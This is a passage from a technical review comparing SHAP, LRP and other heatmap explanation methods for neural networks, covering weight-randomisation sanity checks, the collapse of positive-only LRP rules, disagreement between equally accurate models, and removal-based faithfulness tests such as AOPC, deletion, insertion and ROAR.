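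The last experiment replaced the highest-ranked points of each ECG with values interpolated from their neighbours plus noise, 1% at a time up to 30%. The AUROC fell to about 0.50 with SmoothGrad's ranking, and to about 0.65 with the rankings of DeepLiftSHAP, Input×Gradient and Saliency. With most other methods it ended near 0.75, and with Grad-CAM it was still 0.92.

Together, these results suggest that disagreement with other methods is a poor reason to discard one. DeepLiftSHAP agreed less with its close relatives than they did with each other, yet the points it ranked highest mattered more to the networks than those of most other methods. SmoothGrad is harder to judge. It was the most self-consistent method and did the most damage in the last experiment, but its maps still partly resembled the originals after the network had lost all its learned weights. Some of its stability may therefore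 come from the shape of the heartbeat.

None of the four experiments compared maps of different ECGs. Median beats have a similar shape across recordings, so two methods that both highlight the tall central spike would produce correlated maps even for different ECGs. For most methods, the near-zero correlation after randomisation makes it unlikely that the waveform alone produces the similarity. It doesn't rule out the possibility that all the trained networks rely more heavily on the spike.

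### SHAP and LRP on the Lorenz-63 system

Higgs and colleagues did compare SHAP with LRP, on a much smaller problem. They trained a network to forecast Lorenz-63, a simple chaotic system of three equations. Its state, $(x, y, z)$, moves around two lobes and switches between them at irregular intervals. Three inputs have only eight subsets, so the researchers could calculate exact Shapley values. They applied seven methods to 500 states and obtained nine attributions per state from each method, one for each input-output pair. They pooled the 4,500 values for each method and calculated the Pearson correlations between methods.

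The methods formed three groups: Saliency alone, SHAP with Integrated Gradients, and LRP with Input×Gradient. This means that SHAP and LRP each agreed better with the other method in their group than with each other. The paper shows the correlations between SHAP and LRP as colours in a matrix but does not discuss them in its text.

Within the LRP group, the epsilon and gamma rules had a signed correlation of 0.95 with Input×Gradient, while alpha1-beta0 had only 0.68. The correlations of absolute values were 0.90 and 0.50. In the maps that Higgs and colleagues display, the alpha1-beta0 version uses that rule only in the next-to-last layer and the epsilon rule in all the others. If the correlations come from the same setting, changing the rule in that one layer lowered the signed correlation from 0.95 to 0.68.

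A difference in baselines may not explain why SHAP and LRP fell into separate groups. The researchers used the average state as the baseline for SHAP. If the inputs are standardised, the average state is zero, which is also the implicit reference for Input×Gradient and epsilon-LRP. The methods would still differ, because Input×Gradient evaluates the network only at the sample, while SHAP and Integrated Gradients also evaluate it at other inputs.

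Because the equations of the system are known, Higgs and colleagues could also build a physical reference for each group. They replaced the network's gradients with the derivatives of the true equations in the formulas for Saliency, Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients. They then measured how well each explanation matched each reference. The results for the SHAP and LRP groups depended heavily on which measure they used.

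| Measure | Against the group's own reference | Against the other group's reference |
|---|---|---|
| Sign agreement | 0.90 to 1.00 | 0.65 to 0.76 |
| Correlation of absolute values | 0.86 to 0.99, without alpha1-beta0 | 0.19 to 0.33 |

The two families look fairly similar when judged only by sign agreement, but very different when judged only by the correlation of absolute values. Higgs and colleagues explain that the equations largely fix the signs, so all the references share them, and 50% is again the wrong chance level. Although the ranges do not directly measure agreement between SHAP and LRP, each group matches its own reference closely, so SHAP and LRP probably agreed much better on the direction of an input's effect than on its size.

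The other two measures are also limited by having only three inputs. A method that chose at random would pick the right top input in about one in three cases. Without ties, Spearman correlation over three values can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, so swapping two neighbouring ranks lowers a perfect correlation from 1 to 0.5.

Signs also helped to tell the groups apart, and taking absolute values made them look more alike, as it can in a heatmap. Signed correlations between Saliency and the LRP group ranged from −0.08 to 0.02, while correlations of absolute values were as high as 0.35.

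The explanations matched the physical references least well in the stable lobes, where the network's forecasts were most accurate, and better in the unstable region between them. Higgs and colleagues explain that errors grow slowly in the lobes, so a network can forecast well there without learning the right dynamics. The explanations may have been faithful to a network that was wrong about the physics. Either way, accurate forecasts in one part of the data don't show that the explanations there are physically right.

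The pooled correlations need some caution because, as the earlier example showed, pooling can produce a high value even if the methods disagree within every sample. The averages of rank correlations at single states do not have this problem, which is a good reason to report both kinds.

### Finding regions where explanations agree

If agreement varies between samples, it may be possible to predict where it will be high. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for doing this with explanations that work by removing features. It traces disagreement to two sources. One is interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another and each method divides the joint effect differently. The other is dependence between features, which matters because methods fill in missing values differently.

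Their example has four features and the model

$$f = 3X_1X_2 + X_3 + 2X_4$$

Here $X_1$ is a random number with an average of zero, $X_2$ and $X_3$ are each 1 or −1 with equal probability, and $X_4$ tends to be higher when $X_3$ is 1. Consider a sample with $X_1 = 2$ and $X_2 = 1$. One method might measure the effect of adding $X_1$ when no other feature is present, which is 0 because $X_2$ is unknown and its positive and negative values cancel out. Another method might measure the effect of removing $X_1$ when all the others are present, which is 6. The Shapley value splits the interaction equally between $X_1$ and $X_2$, so it gives $X_1$ a value of 3.

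If the analysis covers only samples with $X_2 = 1$, the first term of the model becomes $3X_1$ and no interaction is left. All three methods then give $X_1$ a value of 6. Splitting the data by $X_3$ removes the other source of disagreement, because within each half $X_4$ no longer carries information about $X_3$.

GRANITE searches for such splits automatically. It defines the disagreement in a region as the average difference between two explanations, summed over the features. It then divides the data step by step, like a decision tree, to minimize the total disagreement. Herbinger and colleagues prove that if two methods fill in missing features in the same way, the difference between them consists entirely of interaction terms. The two methods must therefore agree more closely in regions where interactions are weak.

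Restricting the comparison to the region to reach agreement raised the Shapley value of $X_1$ from 3 to 6, although neither the sample nor the model changed. Within the region, the method compares the sample only with others that have $X_2 = 1$, so $X_2$ gets no credit. A reader who sees only this regional result might think that $X_2$ never matters.

The proofs do not cover LRP, which never removes features, but the same idea can be used to compare LRP with SHAP. A researcher could calculate the SHAP–LRP similarity for each sample and fit a small decision tree to predict it from the input features, or from properties such as the class and the network's confidence. The tree might show that the methods agree on clear recordings and diverge on noisy ones. Because the tree is fitted to find regions of high agreement, some regions will show it by chance, so the researcher should report the similarity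 on samples that were not used to fit the tree. The researcher should also report the similarity for mismatched pairs from the same region, because samples that closely resemble each other will also have similar maps.

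## Testing whether the maps depend on what the model learned

SHAP and LRP maps can agree far better on matched pairs than on mismatched ones even if the network has learned nothing. On a white digit against a black background, for example, both maps take the shape of that digit. A mismatched pair doesn't share the shape, so the mismatched-pair control can't show whether the agreement depends on what the network learned. To test that, a researcher has to keep the sample and change the network.

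### Replacing the weights layer by layer

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed weight randomisation as a test of this kind:

1. Compute the heatmap of a sample for one class of the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the output layer with random numbers, like those a network has before training.
3. Compute the map again for the same sample and class, with the same settings.
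4. Measure how similar the new map is to the original.
5. Randomise the next layer down as well, and repeat steps 3 and 4 until no learned weights are left.

A map that stays the same as the network's weights are randomised can't explain what the network learned. In a variant of the test, the researchers randomised one layer at a time, left the others trained, and got similar results.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" applied the test to Inception v3, which classifies photographs from the ImageNet collection, and to smaller networks that classify digits and pictures of clothing. Maps from the plain gradient and from Grad-CAM changed, as they should. Guided Backpropagation, which passes the gradient back but sets its negative values to zero at every ReLU, kept producing almost the same map.

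For Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient, which are close relatives of Gradient SHAP and epsilon-LRP, the result depended on whether the comparison kept the signs of the attributions. With signs, the rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. With absolute values, the maps stayed similar, and a viewer could still make out the bird in the photograph after several blocks of layers had been randomized.

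Adebayo and colleagues traced this to the multiplication by the input. They multiplied a fixed image by random numbers in place of the gradient and found that the image's structure dominated the result, especially if much of the image was blank. For example, suppose a fifth of the pixels have the value 1, the rest are 0, and the "gradients" are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero. Two such maps have an average signed Pearson correlation of zero, but their absolute values correlate at about 0.58 because both maps are zero on the same four fifths of the image.

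SHAP and LRP maps can also agree for reasons that don't depend on what the model learned. A good control is to measure their agreement again on a copy of the network with random weights. If agreement is 0.70 on the trained network and 0.60 on the random copy, most of the agreement doesn't require training.

Network design can also produce recognisable maps. Adebayo and colleagues worked out the gradient for a single convolutional layer with a random 3-by-3 filter, followed by ReLUs and a sum over the image. In an evenly coloured area, the neurons around a pixel are either all on or all off, so the gradient is constant. At an edge, the pattern of active neurons changes, and so does the gradient. The map therefore traces edges even though the filter is random, which may help explain why the maps in the watermark experiment resembled an edge filter.

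In a companion test, the researchers shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of them. These networks have learned weights, but they can't have learned what separates the classes. Their Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient maps of a digit differed mainly in sign from those of a network trained on the true labels, and still showed the digit clearly. The researchers warned that an analyst could mistake these maps for legitimate explanations.

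### Why positive-only rules lose track of the class

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, ran the test on LRP itself and found that some propagation rules fail for a mathematical reason. Write the shares that one layer passes down as a matrix $Z_l$, in which the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the share of neuron $j$'s relevance that goes to neuron $i$ below. The heatmap is then a product:

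$$R^{(0)} = Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n\,R^{(n)}$$

Under the alpha1-beta0 rule, the matrices that pass relevance from layer to layer have no negative entries. Sixt and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, whose columns all point in the same direction. In that limit, the pattern of relevance at the input is the same whatever relevance starts at the output, and only its overall strength or sign can vary.

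Two neurons per layer are enough to see this. Use the same matrix in every layer:

$$Z = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.4 \\ 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Z^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.61 & 0.52 \\ 0.39 & 0.48 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Z^4 \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.575 & 0.567 \\ 0.425 & 0.433 \end{pmatrix}$$

Let the first column be the map for "cat" and the second the map for "dog". After one layer, the cat map gives more relevance to the first feature and the dog map gives more to the second. Each layer shrinks the difference between the columns to 30% of what it was, and after four layers both maps give about 57% of the relevance to the first feature. If randomising the top layer swapped its two columns, the first feature's share in the cat map would move only from 57.5% to 56.7%, so the test would show almost no change.

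Negative shares can prevent this collapse, though at a price. The columns of

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

also sum to 1, so the matrix conserves relevance. Its fourth power has entries of 41 and −40. The two maps are now easy to tell apart, but each consists of huge attributions that nearly cancel. Sixt and colleagues saw something similar in practice: alpha-beta rules with strong negative weighting avoided the collapse but gave rather noisy maps.

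Their experiments used 200 ImageNet photographs and two standard image networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. In one, they compared the maps for the correct class and a random class of the same network using SSIM, the structural similarity index, which equals 1 for identical images. The methods that collapse scored close to 1, and the others between 0.4 and 0.8. For one photograph, the alpha1-beta0 maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were practically identical. In another experiment, the researchers sent two random sets of relevance down through the network and measured their cosine similarity, which equals 1 when they point in the same direction. Only LRP-0 and DeepLIFT stayed clearly below 0.99 on both networks. The alpha5-beta4 rule converged less strongly on VGG-16 but still converged considerably on ResNet-50.

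A composite rule, with LRP-0 in the final dense layers and an alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers, only partly helped. The VGG-16 maps responded to randomisation, but the dense layers could only make whole areas stronger or weaker, and the details within each area stayed the same. The rule did not help on ResNet-50, because the network averages over all positions before its last layer and the backward pass gives every position the same starting pattern.

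DeepLIFT avoids this failure because its rules let positive and negative relevance influence each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed that mixing, DeepLIFT failed in the same way. The result is reassuring for users of Deep SHAP, which builds on DeepLIFT, although software versions differ in which DeepLIFT rules they use.

Sixt and colleagues suggest that few people noticed the problem because standard image datasets mostly show one object per picture, so nobody had reason to ask for the map of a second class. They also think the problem may be harmless in some applications, such as the Alzheimer's study by Böhle and colleagues, where local features of the tissue may be enough to recognise the disease. Even then, a map that barely depends on the later layers can't show how the network combined those features into a diagnosis.

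*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) instead explains the same failures by the way attributions line up with the input as they pass down through the layers. Under this theory, a map will change if new weights destroy the alignment. The theory doesn't need non-negative matrices, so unlike the rank-one theorem, it also covers Guided Backpropagation.

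Anyone comparing SHAP with LRP can check for the collapse by using LRP to explain the two highest-scoring classes of the same sample, which requires no randomisation. If the LRP maps for the two classes are nearly identical, their agreement with SHAP can't confirm what SHAP shows about either class.

### Objections to the test

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, objected to using weight randomisation to rank methods. Five of the six researchers were among the inventors of LRP, so they had a stake in the result, but others can check their arguments. They first noted that Guided Backpropagation and several LRP variants did poorly under randomisation, yet clearly beat the gradient, Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients in a test that blurred the highest-ranked parts of images and measured the effect on the prediction.

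One reason is that the similarity measures reward noise. For two maps $A$ and $B$, SSIM contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two maps within a patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a small constant. If both maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and the factor is close to zero. A random-number generator would therefore pass the test with an excellent score. Gradients of ReLU networks look a lot like noise, because they jump between neighbouring inputs, and this gives gradient-based maps an advantage.

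Correlation has the same weakness. Suppose a method's maps before and after randomisation correlate at 0.5. Adding independent noise with three times the original variance to each map lowers the correlation to 0.125. The method then appears much more sensitive to the weights, although its maps carry the same information and are harder to read. For Kernel SHAP, repeat runs can correct for this. Two runs on the same network would correlate at 0.25, and dividing 0.125 by 0.25 recovers the 0.5. Repeat runs don't help with noisy gradients, because these are the same every time.

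The other reason is that randomising from the top leaves much of the computation intact. Binder and colleagues write the network as $f(x) = g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ contains the lower layers, which are still trained, and $g$ the random ones above them. If $\phi$ doesn't respond to a pixel, neither can $f$, whatever weights $g$ has. A faithful map is blank at that pixel before and after randomisation, so the two maps should be somewhat similar. The argument also holds for SHAP, since a feature that never affects the output has a Shapley value of zero.

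When everything above the twelfth layer of VGG-16 was randomised with five seeds, LRP maps that mainly used the gamma rule in the convolutional layers still showed lake surfaces and grass as irrelevant, and the outline of a fish and the features of a face remained visible. In ResNet-34, connections that skip layers carry signals past a randomised one. The scores of the 1,000 classes before and after randomising a layer were clearly correlated, and a faithful map should reflect that the network had changed only partly. Reporting how much the target score changed at each step would therefore make a similarity curve easier to interpret.

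These objections are convincing against a ranking of methods, but they don't justify the alpha1-beta0 maps of the cat and the spaniel. Sixt and colleagues produced those maps with one trained network, so neither the noise argument nor the preserved lower layers can explain why two classes that the network distinguishes should have the same map.

The test can also fail a method because of the images used. If every photograph shows one object in the middle, the maps of a trained and a random network may both highlight that object. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that contain two things, such as a digit and a shape. One network learned to name the digit, another learned to name the shape, and a third had random weights. The trained networks' maps highlighted the object each had learned to name and looked different from the random network's maps. Both the plain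 gradient and Guided Backpropagation passed this version of the test, which removes a reason to prefer one over the other.

Passing a randomisation test shows only that the model's weights influence the map, and a method can pass while marking the wrong pixels. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the original layer-by-layer test to a new image classifier, reports low similarity after randomisation, and concludes that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". The result does not support that conclusion, because noise would also have produced low similarity.

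### Results for each SHAP method and LRP rule

Direct tests of SHAP are less common in this literature than tests of related methods. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) shows maps from eight methods and reports that those from DeepLIFT and Deep SHAP change when the model's weights are randomised. *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021), which develops a Shapley-based method for images, randomises all of a small network and finds that the maps from every method it compares break down. This test is easier to pass than one that randomises a few layers at a time, because none of the trained weights remain.

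| Method | Effect of random weights on the map | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP, partition-based SHAP | Should change whenever the network's outputs change | The formula, which uses only outputs |
| Deep SHAP | Changes; ends near zero correlation with the original on ECGs | *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*; Arends and colleagues |
| Gradient SHAP | Ends near zero correlation on ECGs; its relative Integrated Gradients loses the signs but keeps the outline | Arends and colleagues; Adebayo and colleagues |
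| LRP-0, and epsilon with a tiny ε | As for Input×Gradient on ReLU networks: signs change, outline remains | Adebayo and colleagues; Sixt and colleagues |
| LRP gamma | Changes in part; should behave more like alpha1-beta0 as γ grows | Binder and colleagues; the formula |
| LRP alpha1-beta0 | Hardly changes, apart from occasional sign flips | Sixt and colleagues |
| LRP composite, with an alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers | Changes coarsely on VGG-16; still collapses on ResNet-50 | Sixt and colleagues |

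Sixt and colleagues exempt SHAP from the rank-one problem because it uses only the network's inputs and outputs, but they didn't test it. Their reasoning holds for Kernel SHAP, although its maps can still take the shape of the input. The evidence on LRP comes from convolutional networks, so the rules for transformers need to be tested separately.

### Equally accurate models with different maps

A network with random weights is useless, but in practice people more often have to choose between several good networks, whose maps can also differ. On ECGs, most methods' maps changed considerably when researchers retrained the same design, as the previous section reported.

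*Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (Re Depaolini and Hasson, 2026) compares both retrained networks and networks of different designs. The networks predicted how authentic people find AI-generated images, based on ratings of 1,367 images by 25 participants. Re Depaolini and Hasson kept the weights of six pretrained image networks fixed and trained a small add-on ten times for each. They then made maps with Grad-CAM, LIME and a masking method that covers square patches of three sizes.

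Grad-CAM maps were consistent across the ten versions of each design, with an average correlation of 0.99 for four designs, 0.85 for EfficientNetB3 and 0.78 for DenseNet161. Grad-CAM maps from different designs agreed only weakly to moderately. Masking maps from different designs had correlations near zero, except for 0.35 between the two closely related VGG networks.

The figure of 0.99 is less impressive than it seems because Grad-CAM uses a late layer that was the same in all ten versions. Only the add-on had changed. Re Depaolini and Hasson acknowledge that their measure reflects the stability of the add-on, not of the whole network. They also didn't randomise weights themselves or use SHAP or LRP.

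The VGG networks produced some of the steadiest maps, but their predictions had almost no relation to authenticity (0.01 and 0.03) after Re Depaolini and Hasson removed the part that image quality could explain. The other four designs kept a modest relation of 0.15 to 0.24. This adjustment was needed because people's ratings of authenticity and image quality were strongly correlated (0.84). Ten steady maps in a row could therefore come from networks that had learned to recognise sharp, well-made pictures. Steadier maps were also not significantly associated with more accurate predictions.

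*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) studied SHAP on a larger scale, with tabular data instead of images. It trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression on each of 24 datasets, with three random seeds. It compared SHAP rankings only on samples where all five models predicted the same label, about 68% of the test data.

The average Spearman correlation was 0.676 between two tree-based models and 0.415 between a tree-based and a linear one. Across all pairs, 35.4% of correlations were below 0.5. On an income dataset, marital status, relationship and occupation mostly ranked highest for the tree-based XGBoost model, while years of education, sex and age ranked highest for logistic regression. An auditor looking for discrimination by sex could reach opposite conclusions from two models that made the same predictions.

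Thackshanaramana attributes the gap to interactions between features, which trees can represent and a plain linear model can't. That is plausible, but the study's design doesn't rule out other causes. The study computed exact SHAP values for the trees and sampled Kernel SHAP values for the linear model, so the models differed in explanation method as well as type. A controlled comparison found a correlation of 1.000 between XGBoost models with different seeds. But XGBoost doesn't sample data or features under its default settings, so the seeds probably produced the same model each time, and the correlation is weak evidence about the effect of retraining.

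For neural networks, the type of model mattered much less. In a separate comparison, explanations from two neural networks had an average correlation of 0.552, only slightly above the 0.509 between a neural network and a tree-based model. Choosing another neural network could change the explanation almost as much as switching to a tree-based model.

### When a changed map is correct

Such differences can come from the models rather than the explanation method. Suppose two blood markers always have equal values in the training data. One training run might produce the model $f = x_1$ and another $f = x_2$, and the two would make identical predictions for every patient in the dataset. For a patient with both markers at 1, and a baseline of zero, the correct attributions are (1, 0) for the first model and (0, 1) for the second. A method that gave both models the same map would be wrong about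 at least one of them. Changing only the first marker would show which model depends on it, because only that model's output would change.

Exact Shapley values depend only on a model's outputs. If two models give the same output for every input, including those with features set to their baseline, their SHAP maps must match. So if exact SHAP maps with the same baseline differ, the models must give different outputs for some inputs, perhaps only ones that never occur in the data. Sharing a predicted label, as in Thackshanaramana's study, is a much weaker condition than sharing all outputs.

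LRP maps can differ even if the outputs don't. Compare two small networks:

$$f_A = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1), \qquad f_B = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$$

For inputs that are never negative, such as pixel brightness, both networks return $x_1$. At the sample (2, 1), SHAP with a zero baseline and LRP-0 give (2, 0) for both networks. The alpha1-beta0 rule gives (2, 0) for the first network and (1.33, 0.67) for the second. The second network carries $x_2$ through one hidden neuron before subtracting it, so the 0.67 has some basis as a description of the internal route, but it is wrong as a description of what affects the prediction.

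Retrained networks can also serve as a control for agreement between SHAP and LRP. The researcher keeps the sample fixed and compares the SHAP map of one trained network with the LRP map of another. If agreement is 0.60 within a network and 0.40 across networks, part of it is specific to the network being explained. Equal values are harder to interpret, because the two networks may have learned the same thing, or both maps may follow the shape of the sample. A clear gap shows that both maps respond to the network, but not that they mark the features that matter to its output, because the gap can come from the algebra that SHAP and LRP share.

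## Testing the maps by removing the features they mark

If a heatmap correctly marks pixels that raised the score, replacing those pixels should lower it. Removal tests check this on the network itself, so they can give evidence of faithfulness that agreement between SHAP and LRP can't. But the result depends heavily on what replaces the removed pixels.

### From a ranking to a number

In a removal test, the researcher ranks a sample's features by attribution, replaces them one at a time from the highest down, and records the target score after each step. If the ranking is good, the score falls early. The researcher then repeats the test with the features in random order, because replacing enough pixels will lower almost any score.

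Bach and colleagues did this with black-and-white digits, flipping one pixel at a time. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended the test to colour photographs and summarised it as the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \right\rangle$$

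Here $x^{(0)}$ is the original sample, $x^{(k)}$ is the sample after $k$ replacements, $L$ is the number of steps, and the angle brackets denote an average over samples. A larger value means a better ranking. Samek and colleagues filled squares of 9 by 9 pixels with random noise and stopped after 100 squares, or 15.7% of the image. On 5,040 photographs from each of three collections, LRP scored higher than random order, the plain gradient and an older method called deconvolution. Samek and colleagues had helped to invent LRP, and their test did not include SHAP, which did not exist yet.

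Their test also showed that AOPC depends on the network. As a small network improved during training, the AOPC of its heatmaps tended to rise too. Researchers can therefore use AOPC to compare two heatmaps of the same network, but a higher AOPC on another network doesn't mean that its heatmaps are more faithful.

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, proposed the two most widely used versions, deletion and insertion. Deletion removes the highest-ranked pixels from the image, and insertion adds them to an empty or blurred one. Both track the probability $p$ of the predicted class. With equal steps, the areas under the two curves are approximately

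$$\mathrm{DEL} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L} p\bigl(x \text{ without its top } k\bigr), \qquad \mathrm{INS} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L} p\bigl(\text{only the top } k \text{ of } x\bigr)$$

A good map has a low deletion area and a high insertion area. If deletion and AOPC use the same score, steps and replacement values, the deletion area is the original score minus the AOPC, so the two measures rank maps identically. Insertion can rank the maps differently.

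In the two-input network from earlier, at the sample (2, 1), setting $x_2$ to zero lowers the score more than setting $x_1$ to zero, which supports LRP-0 and SHAP with a zero baseline over alpha1-beta0. But replacing $x_1$ with 1 instead of 0 doesn't lower the score at all, so the effect of removing a feature depends on the value that replaces it. The table compares two sets of replacement values over a full test.

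| Removal order | Maps that give this order | Scores with fill (0, 0) | AOPC | Scores with fill (0, 1) | AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_2$, then $x_1$ | LRP-0; SHAP with baseline (0, 0) | 2, 0, 0 | 1.33 | 2, 2, 1 | 0.33 |
| $x_1$, then $x_2$ | LRP alpha1-beta0; SHAP with baseline (0, 1) | 2, 1, 0 | 1.00 | 2, 1, 1 | 0.67 |
| Random (average) | None | | 1.17 | | 0.50 |

When removed features are replaced with zeros, alpha1-beta0 does worse than removing features in random order. With the other fill, alpha1-beta0 does better than LRP-0, which falls below random order. SHAP does best with either fill, but only when its baseline matches the fill.

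The curves also depend only on the order of the features. Exact SHAP gives (0.5, 1.5) and LRP-0 gives (0, 2), but both have the same curve, so we can't use AOPC or deletion to tell which numbers are better.

### Testing the numbers as well as the order

Infidelity does test the numbers. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define it as the average squared gap between the change in score that an explanation predicts and the change that occurs:

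$$\mathrm{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\left[\Bigl(I^{\top}\Phi - \bigl(f(x) - f(x - I)\bigr)\Bigr)^2\right]$$

The vector $I$ is a random change to the input, and $\Phi$ holds each feature's effect per unit of change. SHAP and LRP attributions already include the size of the change, so for them the predicted drop is the sum of the attributions of the removed features.

In the example, setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the score by 1, and setting $x_2$ or both features to zero lowers it by 2. For these three removals, exact SHAP predicts drops of 0.5, 1.5 and 2, with an average squared error of 0.17. LRP-0 predicts 0, 2 and 2, with an error of 0.33. Alpha1-beta0 has an error of 0.63.

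SHAP has a lower error than LRP-0 here because its attributions have the lowest error possible for any pair that adds up to 2. Yeh and colleagues proved more generally that Shapley values minimise infidelity if the test weights the combinations of removed features as Kernel SHAP does in its regression. Kernel SHAP is fitted to the quantity that such a test measures. If the test removed only $x_2$, the error would be 0 for LRP-0 and 0.25 for SHAP.

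Other methods have the same advantage. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) notes that Value Zeroing, which measures the effect of zeroing parts of a language model's input, should in theory set the upper limit on a deletion test that tracks changes in probability. The paper instead counts how often the predicted class flips, which weakens this advantage.

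Some tests are even easier to pass. One checks whether the attributions add up to the difference between the actual and baseline predictions. Sarpong and Commey point out that methods designed to satisfy this condition, including exact SHAP, pass trivially, whatever the network has learned.

### Replacement values and the ranking of methods

Researchers have to choose a replacement value even for a linear model, and the choice can determine which method does best. Take $f = 3x_1 + x_2$ at the sample (1, 5). Setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the output by 3, and setting $x_2$ to zero lowers it by 5, which matches Input×Gradient's ranking of $x_2$ first. But a small change in $x_1$ moves the output three times as much as the same change in $x_2$, which matches the plain gradient's ranking of $x_1$ first.

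*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) proves this for linear models in general. When the test replaces features with zeros, Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients and occlusion get the best possible deletion score. If the test adds uniform noise to the features instead, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad get the best score. On a linear model, LRP-0 and SHAP with a zero baseline both equal Input×Gradient, so they are also guaranteed the best possible score when the test uses zeros.

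For a deep network, Picard and colleagues tested more than 15 methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, with replacements such as zeros, the mean colour, noise, local averages and shuffled pixels. The deletion ranking changed greatly with the replacement. Insertion rankings were much steadier, but this was because insertion mainly rewarded maps that quickly made the image look normal again. Insertion starts from an image with no content, and about 80% of its score came from images that were very unlike anything in the training data.

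*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) describes a related difference between deletion and insertion. A sharp map does well on deletion because the image stays close to the original at first. A more spread-out map helps on insertion because it adds secondary evidence to the blank image sooner.

*Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) reports deletion and insertion scores for epsilon-LRP. On ImageNet, epsilon-LRP tied for the best deletion area (0.014), but its insertion area was only 0.28, against 0.50 for RISE, Petsiuk and colleagues' masking method. DeepLIFT scored almost the same as epsilon-LRP on all three datasets in the survey, as expected from their shared algebra.

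### Inputs the network never saw

A photograph with a thousand grey holes is unlike the images in an ordinary training set. If the network's score falls, it may have lost evidence it relied on, or the holes themselves may have disrupted its prediction.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large the second effect can be. Their network classified 76.68% of ImageNet photographs correctly. After they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. A network trained from scratch on images damaged the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels still held most of the information, but the original network couldn't use it.

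They therefore proposed ROAR (RemOve And Retrain):

1. Compute a heatmap for every image in the training and test sets.
2. Replace the top 10% of pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from random weights on the altered images, and measure their accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat with larger shares of the pixels, up to 90%.

If the heatmaps mark the pixels that matter, networks retrained without those pixels should classify poorly. Hooker and colleagues found that the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation identified important pixels no better than a random ranking. Two methods that combine many noisy gradients, VarGrad and a squared version of SmoothGrad, did much better. The study didn't test SHAP or LRP.

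*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) later applied ROAR to Deep SHAP on small photographs. Accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels were gone. This may have more to do with redundancy than with Deep SHAP marking unimportant pixels, because a new network can often guess a missing pixel from its neighbours.

A heatmap is meant to show which features a particular model uses, but ROAR tests it by training a new model without those features. In the earlier example of two blood markers that are always equal, a faithful map marks the one that the model uses. When that marker is removed, a retrained model uses the other and is just as accurate, so ROAR gives the faithful map a poor result. *GANMEX* (2020) makes the general point that a test without retraining measures the particular model, while ROAR shows more about which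 features matter in the dataset.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model differs from the original and that redundant features can keep accuracy from dropping. They suggest testing many levels of removal, because accuracy should fall once all the redundant copies are gone. This can reveal redundancy in the data, but not which copy the original model used.

Hooker and colleagues' artificial example has the same problem. They gave a linear model 16 features, of which four carried a weak signal about the label and all shared a strong common noise. They then removed the 12 features without a signal first. The original model's accuracy dropped quickly, while ROAR showed no loss until those 12 were gone. They treat this as a success for ROAR, because the ranking was the worst possible. But a linear model can use a feature that contains only noise to cancel the noise in the others,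 as in $f = x_1 - x_2$ when $x_1$ is signal plus noise and $x_2$ is the noise. The original model probably depended on the 12 features in this way. If so, the test without retraining correctly showed that the model relied on them, even though, as ROAR showed, a retrained model could predict the label just as well without them.

ROAR also takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues trained 1,350 networks to evaluate 18 methods at five levels of removal on three datasets, with five training runs for each combination.

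### What the shape of the holes gives away

When the network is retrained, the shape of the removed area can also raise or lower a map's score. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a network that classifies whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good map marks the object, so the removed area is on the side where the object was. A retrained network can use the position of that area to classify the image and lose no accuracy.

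They express this with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing tells you about another. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask that records which pixels are missing, and $x'$ the altered image. Then

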